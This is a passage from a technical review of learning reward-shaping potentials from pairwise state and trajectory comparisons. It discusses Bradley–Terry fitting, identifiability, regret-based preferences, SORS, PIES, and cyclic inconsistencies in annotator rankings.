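The gradient condition holds for cell 2, for example, because the model predicts 10 × 0.8 wins against cell 1 and 10 × 0.3 against cell 3, or 11 in total. Cell 2 has more wins than cell 4 despite its lower score because it took part in twice as many comparisons.

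Now let the annotator compare cells 1 and 4 ten times as well, and suppose it ranks cell 4 higher in eight of them. The chain implied odds of 4 × 7/3 × 9, or 84 to 1, while the direct votes give 4 to 1. No scores can match all four results. The loss is smallest at scores of 0, 0.77, 1.11 and 2.39, with these predictions:

| Comparison | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 over cell 1 | 8 | 6.8 |
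| Cell 3 over cell 2 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Cell 4 over cell 3 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Cell 4 over cell 1 | 8 | 9.2 |

The model's prediction is wrong for every pair, but its total for each cell is right. For example, cell 4 won 9 + 8 = 17 comparisons, and the model predicts 7.8 + 9.2 = 17. The extra votes also shrank all three gaps between neighbours. Votes like these could come from an annotator that misreads a fixed share of its images, however different the images are. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for that kind of error, because under the model mistakes become rare as the gap grows.

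### What rankings cannot determine

Adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change either. Rankings therefore can't determine this additive constant, however many there are. Statisticians fix it with a conventional constraint. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, require the scores to sum to zero, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers a family of such constraints. In a neural network trained without a constraint, the constant depends on the initial weights and the course of training.

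The corridor table shows the same fit with two different constants added to the scores. The constant determines which part of the logistic curve the scores fall on when they are converted to potentials. With u(1) = 0, the potential rises by 0.27, 0.09 and 0.08 from cell to cell. With an average score of zero, it rises by 0.21, 0.19 and 0.33. The annotator's most confident judgement, that cell 4 is better than cell 3, therefore produces the smallest step in the first case and the largest in the second. The constant can also affect how quickly the agent learns, even when it doesn't change the optimal policy.

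The comparison graph has a node for every state and an edge between any two states that the annotator compared. If the graph is disconnected, each connected piece has its own undetermined constant. On the key-and-door grid, if the annotator compares many pairs within each room but none across the door, the rankings don't determine whether the right room scores higher or lower than the left. A network will still return scores for both rooms, but their relative level is inferred only from how similar the states look, and the potential might drop when the agent goes through the door.

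Some separate pieces are harmless. In Lin and colleagues' grids, the goal moves between episodes but not within one, so comparisons of consecutive states never link two layouts with different goals. The agent also never moves between these layouts during an episode, so no shaping term it receives depends on their relative level.

### When all the answers agree

If the annotator ranks a above b ten times out of ten, then c = 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, but never reaches its lower limit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes complete separation, in which some ordering of the items agrees with every answer, as always happens with a perfect annotator. The predicted probabilities of all the answers can then approach 1 together, so no finite scores give the best fit.

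In 1957, Ford found the exact condition for the fitted scores to be finite. For every division of the states into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. Equivalently, if each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the loser to the winner, there must be a path along the arrows from every state to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a connected comparison graph is not enough. Mistaken answers help to meet the condition because they add arrows from better states to worse ones. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) bounds the probability that the condition fails. The bound is smaller when more comparisons cross every division of the items into two groups, and when the odds between compared items are less lopsided.

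Several methods keep the scores finite:

- **Regularisation** adds a penalty for large scores or gaps. For ten unanimous answers and a penalty of half the squared gap, the best gap is 1.63.
- **Adjusted counts** give the losing side some wins. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) proves that a suitable adjustment always yields a unique finite solution. Adding half a win to each side, for instance, turns 10 to 0 into 10.5 to 0.5, and the gap becomes log 21 = 3.04.
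- **Early stopping** ends training while the gap is still growing. For a single freely adjustable gap, the growth soon becomes logarithmic, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3.
- **A bounded output** limits the scores themselves. If they must stay between −1 and 1, no gap can exceed 2, and no predicted probability can exceed 88%.

A logistic function applied after the fit, as in Müller and Kudenko's formula, keeps the potential bounded but does not stop the underlying scores from growing. When the answers for a pair are unanimous, they determine only the direction of the gap between the two scores, and its size depends on the technical settings of the fit. Researchers often label each pair only once, which makes the answer for that pair unanimous by default. Any indication of confidence must then come from contradictions elsewhere in the graph, or between similar pairs that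 the network treats alike.

### Neighbouring states or random pairs

Lin and colleagues compare consecutive states, so their comparison graph follows the moves the agent can make. In a corridor, the graph is a path. Müller and Kudenko compare random pairs, so their graph has many links between distant states.

Shah and colleagues calculated how such designs affect accuracy. For d items and n comparisons, the total squared error of the scores is of order d²/n in the worst case if the annotator compares all pairs equally often. On a path, it lies between d³/n and d⁴/n. With 100 states, a path could therefore need at least 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, ignoring constant factors. Errors in the individual gaps accumulate along the path, and no direct comparisons between distant states correct them. For a two-dimensional grid, the error lies between d²/n and d³/n, so the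 disadvantage is smaller and may vanish.

This comparison overstates the disadvantage of neighbouring pairs for shaping. An agent that moves one step at a time receives only differences between neighbours, so an error that builds up over a hundred steps never appears in a single reward. Shah and colleagues also considered an error measure that counts only the gaps between compared items. Under that measure, the rate is d/n for every connected graph. If all pairs are about equally hard to judge, the gap between two neighbours has roughly the same error under both designs.

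The choice then depends more on which pairs the annotator can rank. A written description can state that the agent has just picked up the key, but two camera images taken one step apart may look almost identical. Random pairs usually differ more clearly, but it may not be obvious which of the two is better. Müller and Kudenko give the example of a robot that has moved an object closer to the goal but lost its grip, compared with one that has a firm grip but has made less progress.

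Neighbouring pairs can also split the graph into two parts, one for each room, if the sample contains no move through the door. Random pairs are likely to link the rooms many times once the store contains images of both.

### Labelling before training or during it

Lin and colleagues collect all their rankings before the agent starts to learn. They sample 2,500 to 6,000 pairs for each grid and 1,000 for each robot-control task. The graph and the potential stay fixed during training, which avoids the complications of a changing potential. But the program must sample states from all over the environment in advance, including states behind locked doors. Lin and colleagues note that this is possible in most simulators but not in the real world.

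Müller and Kudenko label states as the agent finds them. Every 4,000 steps, the vision-language model ranks 20 new pairs, the score network trains further on all the rankings so far, and the program recomputes the shaping rewards of stored transitions. Over a million steps, this produces nearly 5,000 labels. In a test on four tasks, batches of 10, 20 and 40 pairs gave similar results, and only batches of 5 were clearly worse.

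The comparison graph now grows with the agent's experience, and its edges concentrate on the states that the agent visits most. Suppose the agent has just opened the drawer for the first time, and images of the open drawer make up 1% of the store. About 2% of random pairs include at least one of these images, so a batch of 20 pairs contains 0.4 such pairs on average. Several batches may pass before the most useful new states appear in a comparison, and until then their scores depend on how the network generalises from other images. Müller and Kudenko suggest choosing the examples in a more principled way as future work.

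### "No preference" answers

Müller and Kudenko leave "no preference" answers out of the fit, which removes the corresponding edge from the graph. Counting a tie as half a win for each side instead keeps the edge and pulls the two scores together. Suppose the annotator prefers item a six times, prefers item b twice and sees no difference twelve times. The gap between their scores is log(6/2) = 1.10 if the ties are left out and log(12/8) = 0.41 if they count as half-wins.

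Leaving ties out can discard useful information. If every comparison between two groups of states ends in a tie, the annotator has indicated that the groups are about equally good, but the fit treats them as unconnected. This could have had little effect in Müller and Kudenko's data, because ties made up at most 1% of the answers in one set of tasks and 6% to 7% in the other.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

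In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that discarding ties wastes queries. Their method, ERL-VLM, has a vision-language model rate a single image or a short sequence as, for example, bad, average or good. A network estimates a reward for each step. The method rescales the total to between 0 and 1 and divides this range into one interval per rating, choosing the boundaries so that the predicted number of items in each class matches the number given that rating. Training adjusts the network until the totals tend to fall into the right intervals.

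Ratings place every state on one shared scale, so no group of states is disconnected from the rest, provided the annotator applies the scale consistently. But two states with the same rating are left unordered, and finer scales did not solve this. Luu and colleagues tried two, three and four rating classes on two robot tasks. On both tasks, four classes gave worse results than the best smaller number, probably because the model used the finer scale less consistently.

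Ratings also create class imbalance, a problem that comparisons mostly avoid. Early in training, nearly everything the agent does is bad, so many training batches contain only one class and the network learns to predict that class for everything. Luu and colleagues therefore included every class in each batch, gave rare classes more weight, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which helped most.

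With the same number of queries, ERL-VLM outperformed every other method that learns from vision-language models on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. The comparison-based method, RL-VLM-F, roughly matched it at opening a drawer but almost failed on simulated household tasks, where it had only about 75 comparisons per task. These results come from three training runs per method and do not isolate the effect of ratings, since ERL-VLM also had a different loss and better-balanced batches. Both methods used the learned function directly as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons produce the better potential.

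Shah and colleagues found that, apart from constant factors, error falls at the same rate with the number of answers for numerical scores as for comparisons. Their theory therefore favours neither format in general, and the better choice is the one the annotator can answer with less noise. This is consistent with both Luu and colleagues' results and Klissarov and colleagues' finding in favour of preferences over numerical scores. Choosing between bad, average and good requires much less precision than giving a number on an open scale.

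## Can comparisons of whole trajectories teach a potential?

The fitting procedure above uses comparisons of single states. In most preference data, the annotator instead picks the better of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) or fragments (pieces of longer trajectories). Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most methods for learning from such data assume that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. On that assumption, comparisons of complete trajectories contain little or no information about a potential.

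### If annotators add up rewards

The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model with returns in place of scores:

P(path 1 above path 2) = sig(return of path 1 − return of path 2)

Suppose the annotator already takes a potential into account and judges trajectories by R + F. The shaping terms telescope, so they change the return of a T-step trajectory by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the first and last states but not on the states in between.

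For example, suppose an agent can reach a diagonally adjacent cell by moving right and then up, or up and then right. Neither route earns any task reward. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 0.2 in the starting cell, 0.5 in the cell to its right, 0.1 in the cell above it and 0.8 in the destination.

| Route | First shaping term | Second shaping term | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.448 |
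| Up, then right | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.11 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 | −0.11 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.448 |

The annotator picks each route half the time, and would still do so if the upper cell had a potential of −50. Comparing the two middle cells directly would have shown which is more promising.

Fragments that end in different states contain some information about the potential. If two fragments start in the same state and end in b and c after T steps, shaping changes the difference between their returns by γᵀ[Φ(b) − Φ(c)]. With γ = 0.9, this change is 90% of the difference in potential after one step and about 0.5% after 50 steps. The change is zero for two endless trajectories from the same start, and also for two complete episodes from the same start if the terminal potential is zero.

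### Which comparisons leave shaping undetermined

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of each kind can determine about a reward function. They assume finitely many states, a discount factor below 1 and a potential of zero in terminal states. In their results, a complete trajectory is endless and starts in one of the task's initial states, while a fragment can start in any state and have any length. Noisy comparisons follow the formula above, except that the returns may be multiplied by a constant.

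| Data | Shaping that remains undetermined | What else remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Any potential that is 0 in every initial state | Rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Any potential with the same value in every initial state | Rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None | Rewards of impossible transitions |
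| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least any potential with the same value in every initial state | At least the scale of the reward and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At most shaping that preserves the order and the zeros of all single-step rewards | At least the scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible transitions |

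If the task has only one initial state, every potential has "the same value in every initial state", so comparisons of complete trajectories give no information about Φ. With several initial states, they show only how Φ differs between those states.

Noisy comparisons of fragments are so informative because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment. The log-odds of such a comparison are proportional to the reward for that step. In practice, annotators usually compare clips of equal length. When the lengths are equal, adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the answers, but it can change the optimal policy if some policies end the episode sooner than others.

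The noise is also useful, for the same reason as with single states, but some loss functions discard the information in it. Muslimani and colleagues propose one called Soft-TAC, based on the hyperbolic tangent of the difference in return. In the limit where the tangent becomes a step function, label errors do not move the loss's minimum, provided the annotator labels each pair correctly more than half the time. But in that limit, every reward function that orders all the pairs correctly has the same loss, so the fit no longer depends on how consistently the annotator labeled each pair.

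Even data that fully determine the reward may not yield a potential. If annotators judge only by a sparse task reward, a model that fits their judgments perfectly will recover that same sparse reward.

### If annotators judge by regret

People may not judge clips by adding up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one clip the car heads for the wall but has not hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so an annotator who adds up rewards prefers the clip in which the car is about to crash.

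Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour departs from optimal behaviour. They define it with the optimal advantage,

A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a fragment is minus the sum of its advantages, and the annotator tends to choose the fragment with less regret:

P(path 1 above path 2) = sig(regret of path 2 − regret of path 1)

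Shaping cannot change these probabilities, because it lowers both Q∗(s, a) and V∗(s) by Φ(s). In the earlier example on the key's cell, walking away first has an advantage of −0.08 with or without shaping. So regret labels cannot reveal whether the annotator had R or R + F in mind, even for fragments with different starts and ends.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better than the summed-reward model and led to policies better aligned with what people wanted. The regret model assumes that annotators recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible in a task they don't know well. The two models make identical predictions for complete episodes from the same start in a deterministic task without discounting, so the distinction matters mainly for fragments.

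### The advantage is already a shaped reward

Although regret labels do not depend on the potential in the annotator's reward, they do contain information about V∗, the potential that Ng and colleagues recommended. In a deterministic task, where an action always leads to the same next state, Q∗(s, a) equals R + γV∗(s'), and therefore

A∗(s, a) = R + γV∗(s') − V∗(s)

The optimal advantage is the task reward plus the shaping term for Φ = V∗. With random outcomes, it is the average of that sum over the possible next states. For an agent three steps from the goal in a grid with γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 0.81. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A step away leads to a state worth 0.729 and has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154, so the agent learns immediately that stepping away was a mistake.

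*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that many researchers have used this shaped reward without knowing it. If people judge by regret, a reward model fitted on the assumption that they judge by summed reward approximates A∗. Using the exact A∗ as the reward preserves the optimal policies, which could explain why the summed-reward method works well even though it describes human judgement poorly.

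The approximation is less safe. Suppose the fit puts every advantage 0.2 too high, an error that can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length. Going straight to the goal from three steps away now earns 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.54. Stepping away and back forever alternately earns 0.046 and 0.2, for a discounted total of 1.19, so the agent avoids the goal. Knox and colleagues found that treating the learned advantage as a reward can do such damage only if its maximum over the actions is nonzero in some state. How much damage it does depends on the highest total the agent can collect on a loop.

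They therefore recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, because a constant error does not change which action that is. If the task reward and the transitions are known, one could also recover V∗ by working backwards from the goal with the formula above. But an agent with an accurate advantage function can already choose the best action in every state, so it does not need a potential.

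### Ranking trajectories by the sparse reward

A program can rank trajectories by their task reward, without an annotator. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in a method called SORS. The agent collects trajectories, and the program ranks pairs of them by their sparse return. A network then learns a reward for every step, so that higher-ranked trajectories have higher total rewards. The agent trains on the learned reward alone, and the cycle repeats.

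The theorem on potential-based shaping does not apply because the learned reward replaces R. Memarian and colleagues instead prove that, in a deterministic task, two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they rank all finite trajectories in the same order.

This condition is stricter than it looks, because it covers trajectories of every length. In the key-and-door grid, every single step that doesn't reach the goal has a return of 0. All these steps tie, so they must all have the same learned reward, x. Two such steps in a row also have a return of 0, so they must tie with one step:

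x + γx = x

This is only possible if x = 0, so a learned reward that meets the condition exactly is zero wherever the sparse reward is zero and gives the agent no extra guidance. This agrees with the result of Skalse and colleagues for error-free comparisons of fragments.

A reward learned only from rankings of complete episodes can still be dense. In a deterministic task with a fixed start, if the learned reward orders the episodes correctly, the best episode remains the best, so the agent still behaves optimally from that start. With random outcomes, the correct order doesn't guarantee optimal behavior. Suppose a safe route has a return of 0.5, and a risky one has a return of 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.55. A learned reward that changes 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the other returns alone keeps the order but gives the safe route the higher average return.

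Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. They tested SORS on six simulated walking and swimming tasks in which the agent received its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. SORS learned faster than the same algorithm with the delayed reward on all six tasks, and on five it roughly matched or exceeded training with the original dense reward. They decided against using the learned reward as a potential because the agent can "learn away" the effect of a potential over time. That property also protects the optimal policy, and they did not compare the two options in experiments.

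SORS needs some variation in the sparse reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that it can fail when no trajectory earns any reward, because all trajectories then tie. On the key-and-door grid, SORS could not help the agent until the agent had reached the goal at least once by chance. A person or an AI model, however, can prefer a failed attempt in which the agent got the key to one in which it didn't.

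### Several agents at once

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) extends SORS to tasks with several agents. It gives conditions under which the learned rewards preserve Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that, with the other agents' policies fixed, each agent's learned reward ranks all its trajectories in the same order as its original reward. But the agents in the experiments sample their actions from a learned distribution, so each agent faces random outcomes even on a deterministic grid.

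The ARMS experiments used a 20-by-20 map where agents had to reach a series of goals without colliding. The original reward, given every 20 steps, was 0.01 for each waypoint an agent reached on its planned route. With 16 independently trained agents, the cumulative reward was about 2,156 for ARMS, 1,307 for shaping with a potential based on grid distance, and 1,213 without shaping.

Yet the agents trained with ARMS hardly ever reached a goal. At the exploration setting used for these results, they averaged 0.002 goals per time step, or about one goal in two episodes for all 16 agents together. They had learned to step back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward on half of their moves, like the bicycle that rode in circles. Stronger exploration raised the average to 0.031, or about eight goals per episode. Abboud and Gal report this rate only for ARMS, so we can't tell whether it reached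 more goals than the other methods. The distance potential was also a weak competitor because it ignores the obstacles that cover 30% of the map.

### Turning an arbitrary reward into a potential

A reward learned from trajectories rates actions, like the advice that Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn into a potential. Their method accepts any bounded reward as advice, and they wanted the shaping term to equal it:

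γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a)

Rearranged, this gives

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

This has the form of a Bellman equation, in which Φ is the value function for a reward equal to the negative of the advice. The agent can therefore learn Φ alongside its ordinary Q-values, using the same method. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero everywhere, because the shaped and original Q-values then differ only by Φ₀ = 0.

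Behboudian and colleagues found the error in this claim. For an agent in state s at time t, the future shaping terms sum to −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the current potential rather than the initial one. Φ₀ is correct only for the first action of the first episode. Since Φₜ depends on the action, it can change which action looks best. Once Φ has converged, the shaping term equals the advice, so the agent receives the advice as an ordinary bonus. With γ = 0.3, an agent that gets advice of 1 for every step it stays away from the goal can collect 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43, more than the reward of 1 for finishing.

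A test on a two-by-two grid confirmed the problem, using an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ back to the shaped Q-values before choosing an action fixed this, but with a good expert the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative. The correction adds the latest, most negative values to Q-values learned with earlier ones, which discourages the actions the expert recommends.

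Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the optimal policy despite bad advice. Good advice sped up learning slightly on the small grid and more clearly on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the decay length to suit the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one on the small grid. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot make that choice in advance.

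PIES accepts any bounded reward as advice, so it could also use one fitted to trajectory rankings, although its experiments used only hand-written advice. One could instead estimate the value function of the learned reward and use it as a potential over states, set to zero at the end of each episode. This keeps the original guarantee, because the potential no longer depends on the action. But estimating that value function is itself a reinforcement learning problem, whereas a model fitted to comparisons of single states provides a potential directly.

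## When do inconsistent rankings cancel out, and when do they not?

Lin and colleagues built their method on the idea that contradictory answers about a pair of states do little harm, because they pull the two scores together and leave the agent with a reward near zero. They treat inconsistent rankings as an approximation of ranking errors, and Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, extends the idea to tasks with several agents. It holds when no other comparison affects the pair and the errors vary from one answer to the next. Other comparisons can keep the two scores apart even when the direct answers are evenly split, and an annotator that repeats the same mistake produces a large gap between the scores in the wrong direction.

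### The theorem and its proof

According to Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1, the scores of two states converge to the same value as the confidence c approaches 0.5.

The proof starts from a lemma. Adding up the cross-entropy loss over repeated answers gives the same result as counting each pair once and weighting the two possible answers by their confidence. If the model predicts the first answer with probability p, one pair therefore contributes

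−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

At c = 0.5 this becomes −½ log(p(1 − p)). The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼, so the contribution has its minimum there, log 2 (about 0.69). A predicted probability of ½ means the two scores are equal.

For other values of c, the best gap for a single pair is the log-odds of the confidence. The last row of the table gives the extra loss from setting the gap to zero instead.

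| Confidence c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Extra loss at a gap of zero | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Lin and colleagues illustrated the theorem with heat maps of the grid with two locked doors. They trained the scoring network on three artificial sets of rankings and coloured each cell by the network's score for the state with the agent in that cell. With correct, unanimous rankings, the scores rose smoothly from the starting room to the final room, roughly along the correct route. With every pair at 50% confidence, all cells had the same score. The third set had 50% confidence for pairs where the agent was inside one block of cells and unanimous rankings everywhere else. The scores outside the block kept their correct slope.

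The uniform 50% map is the easiest case for the theorem because equal scores fit all the answers exactly. In the mixed case, the result inside the block should depend on whether the agent can walk around it. If every route passes through the block, the scores can stay flat across it and continue to rise on the other side. If a route leads around it, the confident rankings along that route put the far side above the near side, so the scores inside the block have to rise from one side to the other.

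### When other comparisons involve the same states

The proof splits the loss into one pair's contribution and the loss on all other data. It then minimises the first part as if the second were fixed. But if the annotator also compared either state with a third one, changing the two states' scores changes the second part too.

Suppose the annotator compares three states, A, B and C, equally often. Its answers on A and B are split 50/50. It ranks C above A in 90% of answers and B above C in 90%. By symmetry, C ends up halfway between the other two, a distance x from each. At the minimum of the loss, B's predicted wins must match its observed wins:

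sig(2x) + sig(x) = 0.5 + 0.9

The solution is x = 0.576, so B scores about 1.15 higher than A, although the direct comparisons between them were split evenly. The model predicts that B beats A 76% of the time instead of 50%, and it predicts 64% instead of 90% for each of the other two comparisons.

Asking ten times as many questions about every pair would not close this gap, because the proportions would stay the same. The gap would shrink to 0.15 if only the questions about A and B increased tenfold, provided that the loss counts every answer. Lin and colleagues' loss averages the answers for each pair, so extra questions about one pair do not give it more weight.

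The remaining gap can be useful. Take four cells that form a square in an open room, with the goal somewhere beyond the top right corner, so that moving up or right brings the agent closer. For three of the four moves, the annotator prefers the closer cell in 90% of its answers, but it is split 50/50 on whether the top left cell is better than the bottom left one. The fit correctly puts the top left cell higher, by 0.23, because it also draws on the other three comparisons. If those had been wrong, they would have pushed the fit in the wrong direction.

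The theorem holds as stated when the compared pairs form no loops. Removing the comparison between A and B then splits the comparison graph into two parts. Adding a constant to all the scores in one part changes the gap between A and B and no other compared gap, so the fit can match the answers for that pair exactly. The same argument works for any single comparison that is the only link between two parts of the graph, even if there are loops elsewhere. (It assumes that every state has its own score. In a neural network, the shared weights can move the gap a little even without a loop.)

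In the one-door grid, unlocking the door is such a link. The agent can unlock it only from the cell in front of the door while holding the key, so each layout of the grid has one state just before unlocking and one just after. If the annotator's answers on that pair are split evenly, no other comparison of consecutive states can correct them, and the agent gets no guidance at the step that matters most.

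### Confident answers that cancel

If the annotator in the three-state example were also confident that A is better than B, its answers would form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, each at 90%. Every state would win 90% of one comparison and 10% of another, so all three would have the same number of wins and the fit would give them equal scores. Equal scores provide no guidance, even though the annotator is confident about every pair.

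*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2011) presents HodgeRank, a method that explains both examples. It attaches a number to each step from one compared state to another, such as the log-odds that the annotator prefers the second state. If these numbers were differences between scores, they would add up to zero around every loop, for the same reason that an agent gains nothing from potentials by walking in a circle. HodgeRank splits the numbers into a gradient part, which consists of score differences, and a cyclic part, which flows around loops. It chooses the scores by least squares to make the cyclic part as small as possible.

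In a triangle with equal weights, the cyclic part of each step is the sum around the loop divided by three. When the answers on A and B are evenly split, the sum from A to C to B and back to A is log 9 + log 9 + 0 = 4.39, and a third of that is 1.46. The step from B to A is 0, so subtracting the cyclic part leaves −1.46, and the gradient part puts B above A by 1.46. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 1.15 because it minimises a different loss.

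The table shows what happens as the direct answers change while the other two comparisons stay at 90%. Each gap is B's score minus A's.

| Share of answers with A above B | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from the direct answers alone | 2.20 | 0 | −1.10 | −2.20 |
| Gap in the Bradley–Terry fit | 3.27 | 1.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gap in the gradient part | 2.93 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Cyclic part of each step | 0.73 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
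| Cyclic share of the squared log-odds | 11% | 67% | 93% | 100% |

When the annotator prefers A to B 75% of the time, both fits still score B higher. The scores become equal only when the annotator is as confident in the direct answers as in the two answers they contradict. An even split on a pair is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal scores.

Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the cyclic part to judge how far to trust the ranking. A designer could calculate it from the rankings before training any agent. Checking only triangles, the simplest loops, is not enough. In one of their examples, every triangle is consistent but a loop of six items is not. On the key-and-door grid, where each action changes the agent's cell, the key or the door, comparisons of consecutive states never form a triangle. The shortest loops have four states, so checking triangles would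 miss any inconsistency in the rankings.

Where the cycles occur also matters. If they mostly involve states with similar scores, the broad ranking can be reliable even though the order of those states is not. A shaping term depends on the difference in score between consecutive states, which often have similar scores, so an agent may receive poor guidance from step to step even when the scores correctly separate the early stages of a task from the late ones.

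Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles can arise even without random mistakes, when one person judges by several criteria. Suppose an annotator compares a robot's states by its grip, the position of its arm and how far it has opened a drawer, and prefers whichever state is better on two of the three. State A has the best grip and the worst arm position, B has the best arm position and the least open drawer, and C has the most open drawer and the worst grip. If each state is in the middle on its remaining criterion, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Asking again will give the same answers. The optimal value V∗ assigns one number to each state, so it cannot rank them in a cycle, and at least one of the three answers must disagree with V∗.

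Language models produce cycles when they compare texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 0.020 for labels from GPT-4o. In its pairwise ranking tests, asking the models to reason before answering made them more accurate but more intransitive. According to *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were generally more common when the systems it compared were closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout. If the same is true of states, cycles should be especially common in comparisons of consecutive states, which differ by only one action.

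### Errors that vary from answer to answer

Repeated queries help most when errors are independent across answers. If an annotator is right 60% of the time on every pair, the share of correct answers approaches 0.6 as queries accumulate, and the gap approaches 0.41 in the right direction. An annotator who made no mistakes would produce a much larger gap. Independent errors therefore shrink the gap but, on average, don't change its sign.

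With few queries, the result still depends heavily on chance. With ten queries at 60% accuracy, the right answer gets a majority 63% of the time, ties 20% of the time, and loses 17% of the time. For a pair outside any loop, a tie gives the zero gap that the theorem predicts, while a wrong majority gives a gap in the wrong direction.

Lin and colleagues' artificial rankings contain only errors of this kind. They made several copies of the correct rankings and added random errors to each until it was between 60% and 90% accurate. Their finding that more queries improved training therefore applies to independent errors and may not carry over to a real language model.

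Even with a single query per pair, the fit can correct some independent errors. Each state gets one score, so the scores cannot reproduce a cycle and must contradict some of the answers. The network's shared weights also help, as the results for the grid with one locked door suggested. The table lists those results with Lin and colleagues' results for the other two grids, each based on 1,000 pairs of states. The first figure is the accuracy of the rankings, and the second is the accuracy of the fitted scores.

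| Annotator | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The fitted scores were more accurate than the rankings in nine of the twelve cases, and equally accurate in the three cases with GPT-4. Fitting the scores removed 60% to 73% of the errors of Llama-3 70B, but only 2% to 26% of those of Llama-3 8B. This could be partly because Llama-3 8B's answers had a weaker signal. The model may also have repeated the same mistakes on similar states, which averaging would not remove. The accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. GPT-4's few errors remained after the fit, as repeated errors would, although rounding could hide a small improvement.

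### Errors that the annotator repeats

A systematic error is one that the annotator repeats when asked again. Suppose a language model fails to account for the locked door and, in 95% of its answers, ranks the cell in front of the door, without the key, above the key's cell. Taken alone, these answers make the score of the cell in front of the door 2.94 higher than that of the key's cell, when it should be lower. The resulting guidance is confident and strong, but it leads the agent away from the key.

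You can't tell from overall accuracy how many errors are systematic. An annotator that is right 60% of the time on every pair has the same overall accuracy as one that is right 90% of the time on five pairs out of eight and 10% of the time on the other three, but the second annotator's errors are concentrated on those three pairs.

| | Right majority | Tie | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, either annotator | 60% | none | 40% |
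| Ten queries, independent errors | 63.3% | 20.1% | 16.6% |
| Ten queries, concentrated errors | 62.4% | 0.1% | 37.4% |
| A hundred queries, independent errors | 97.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
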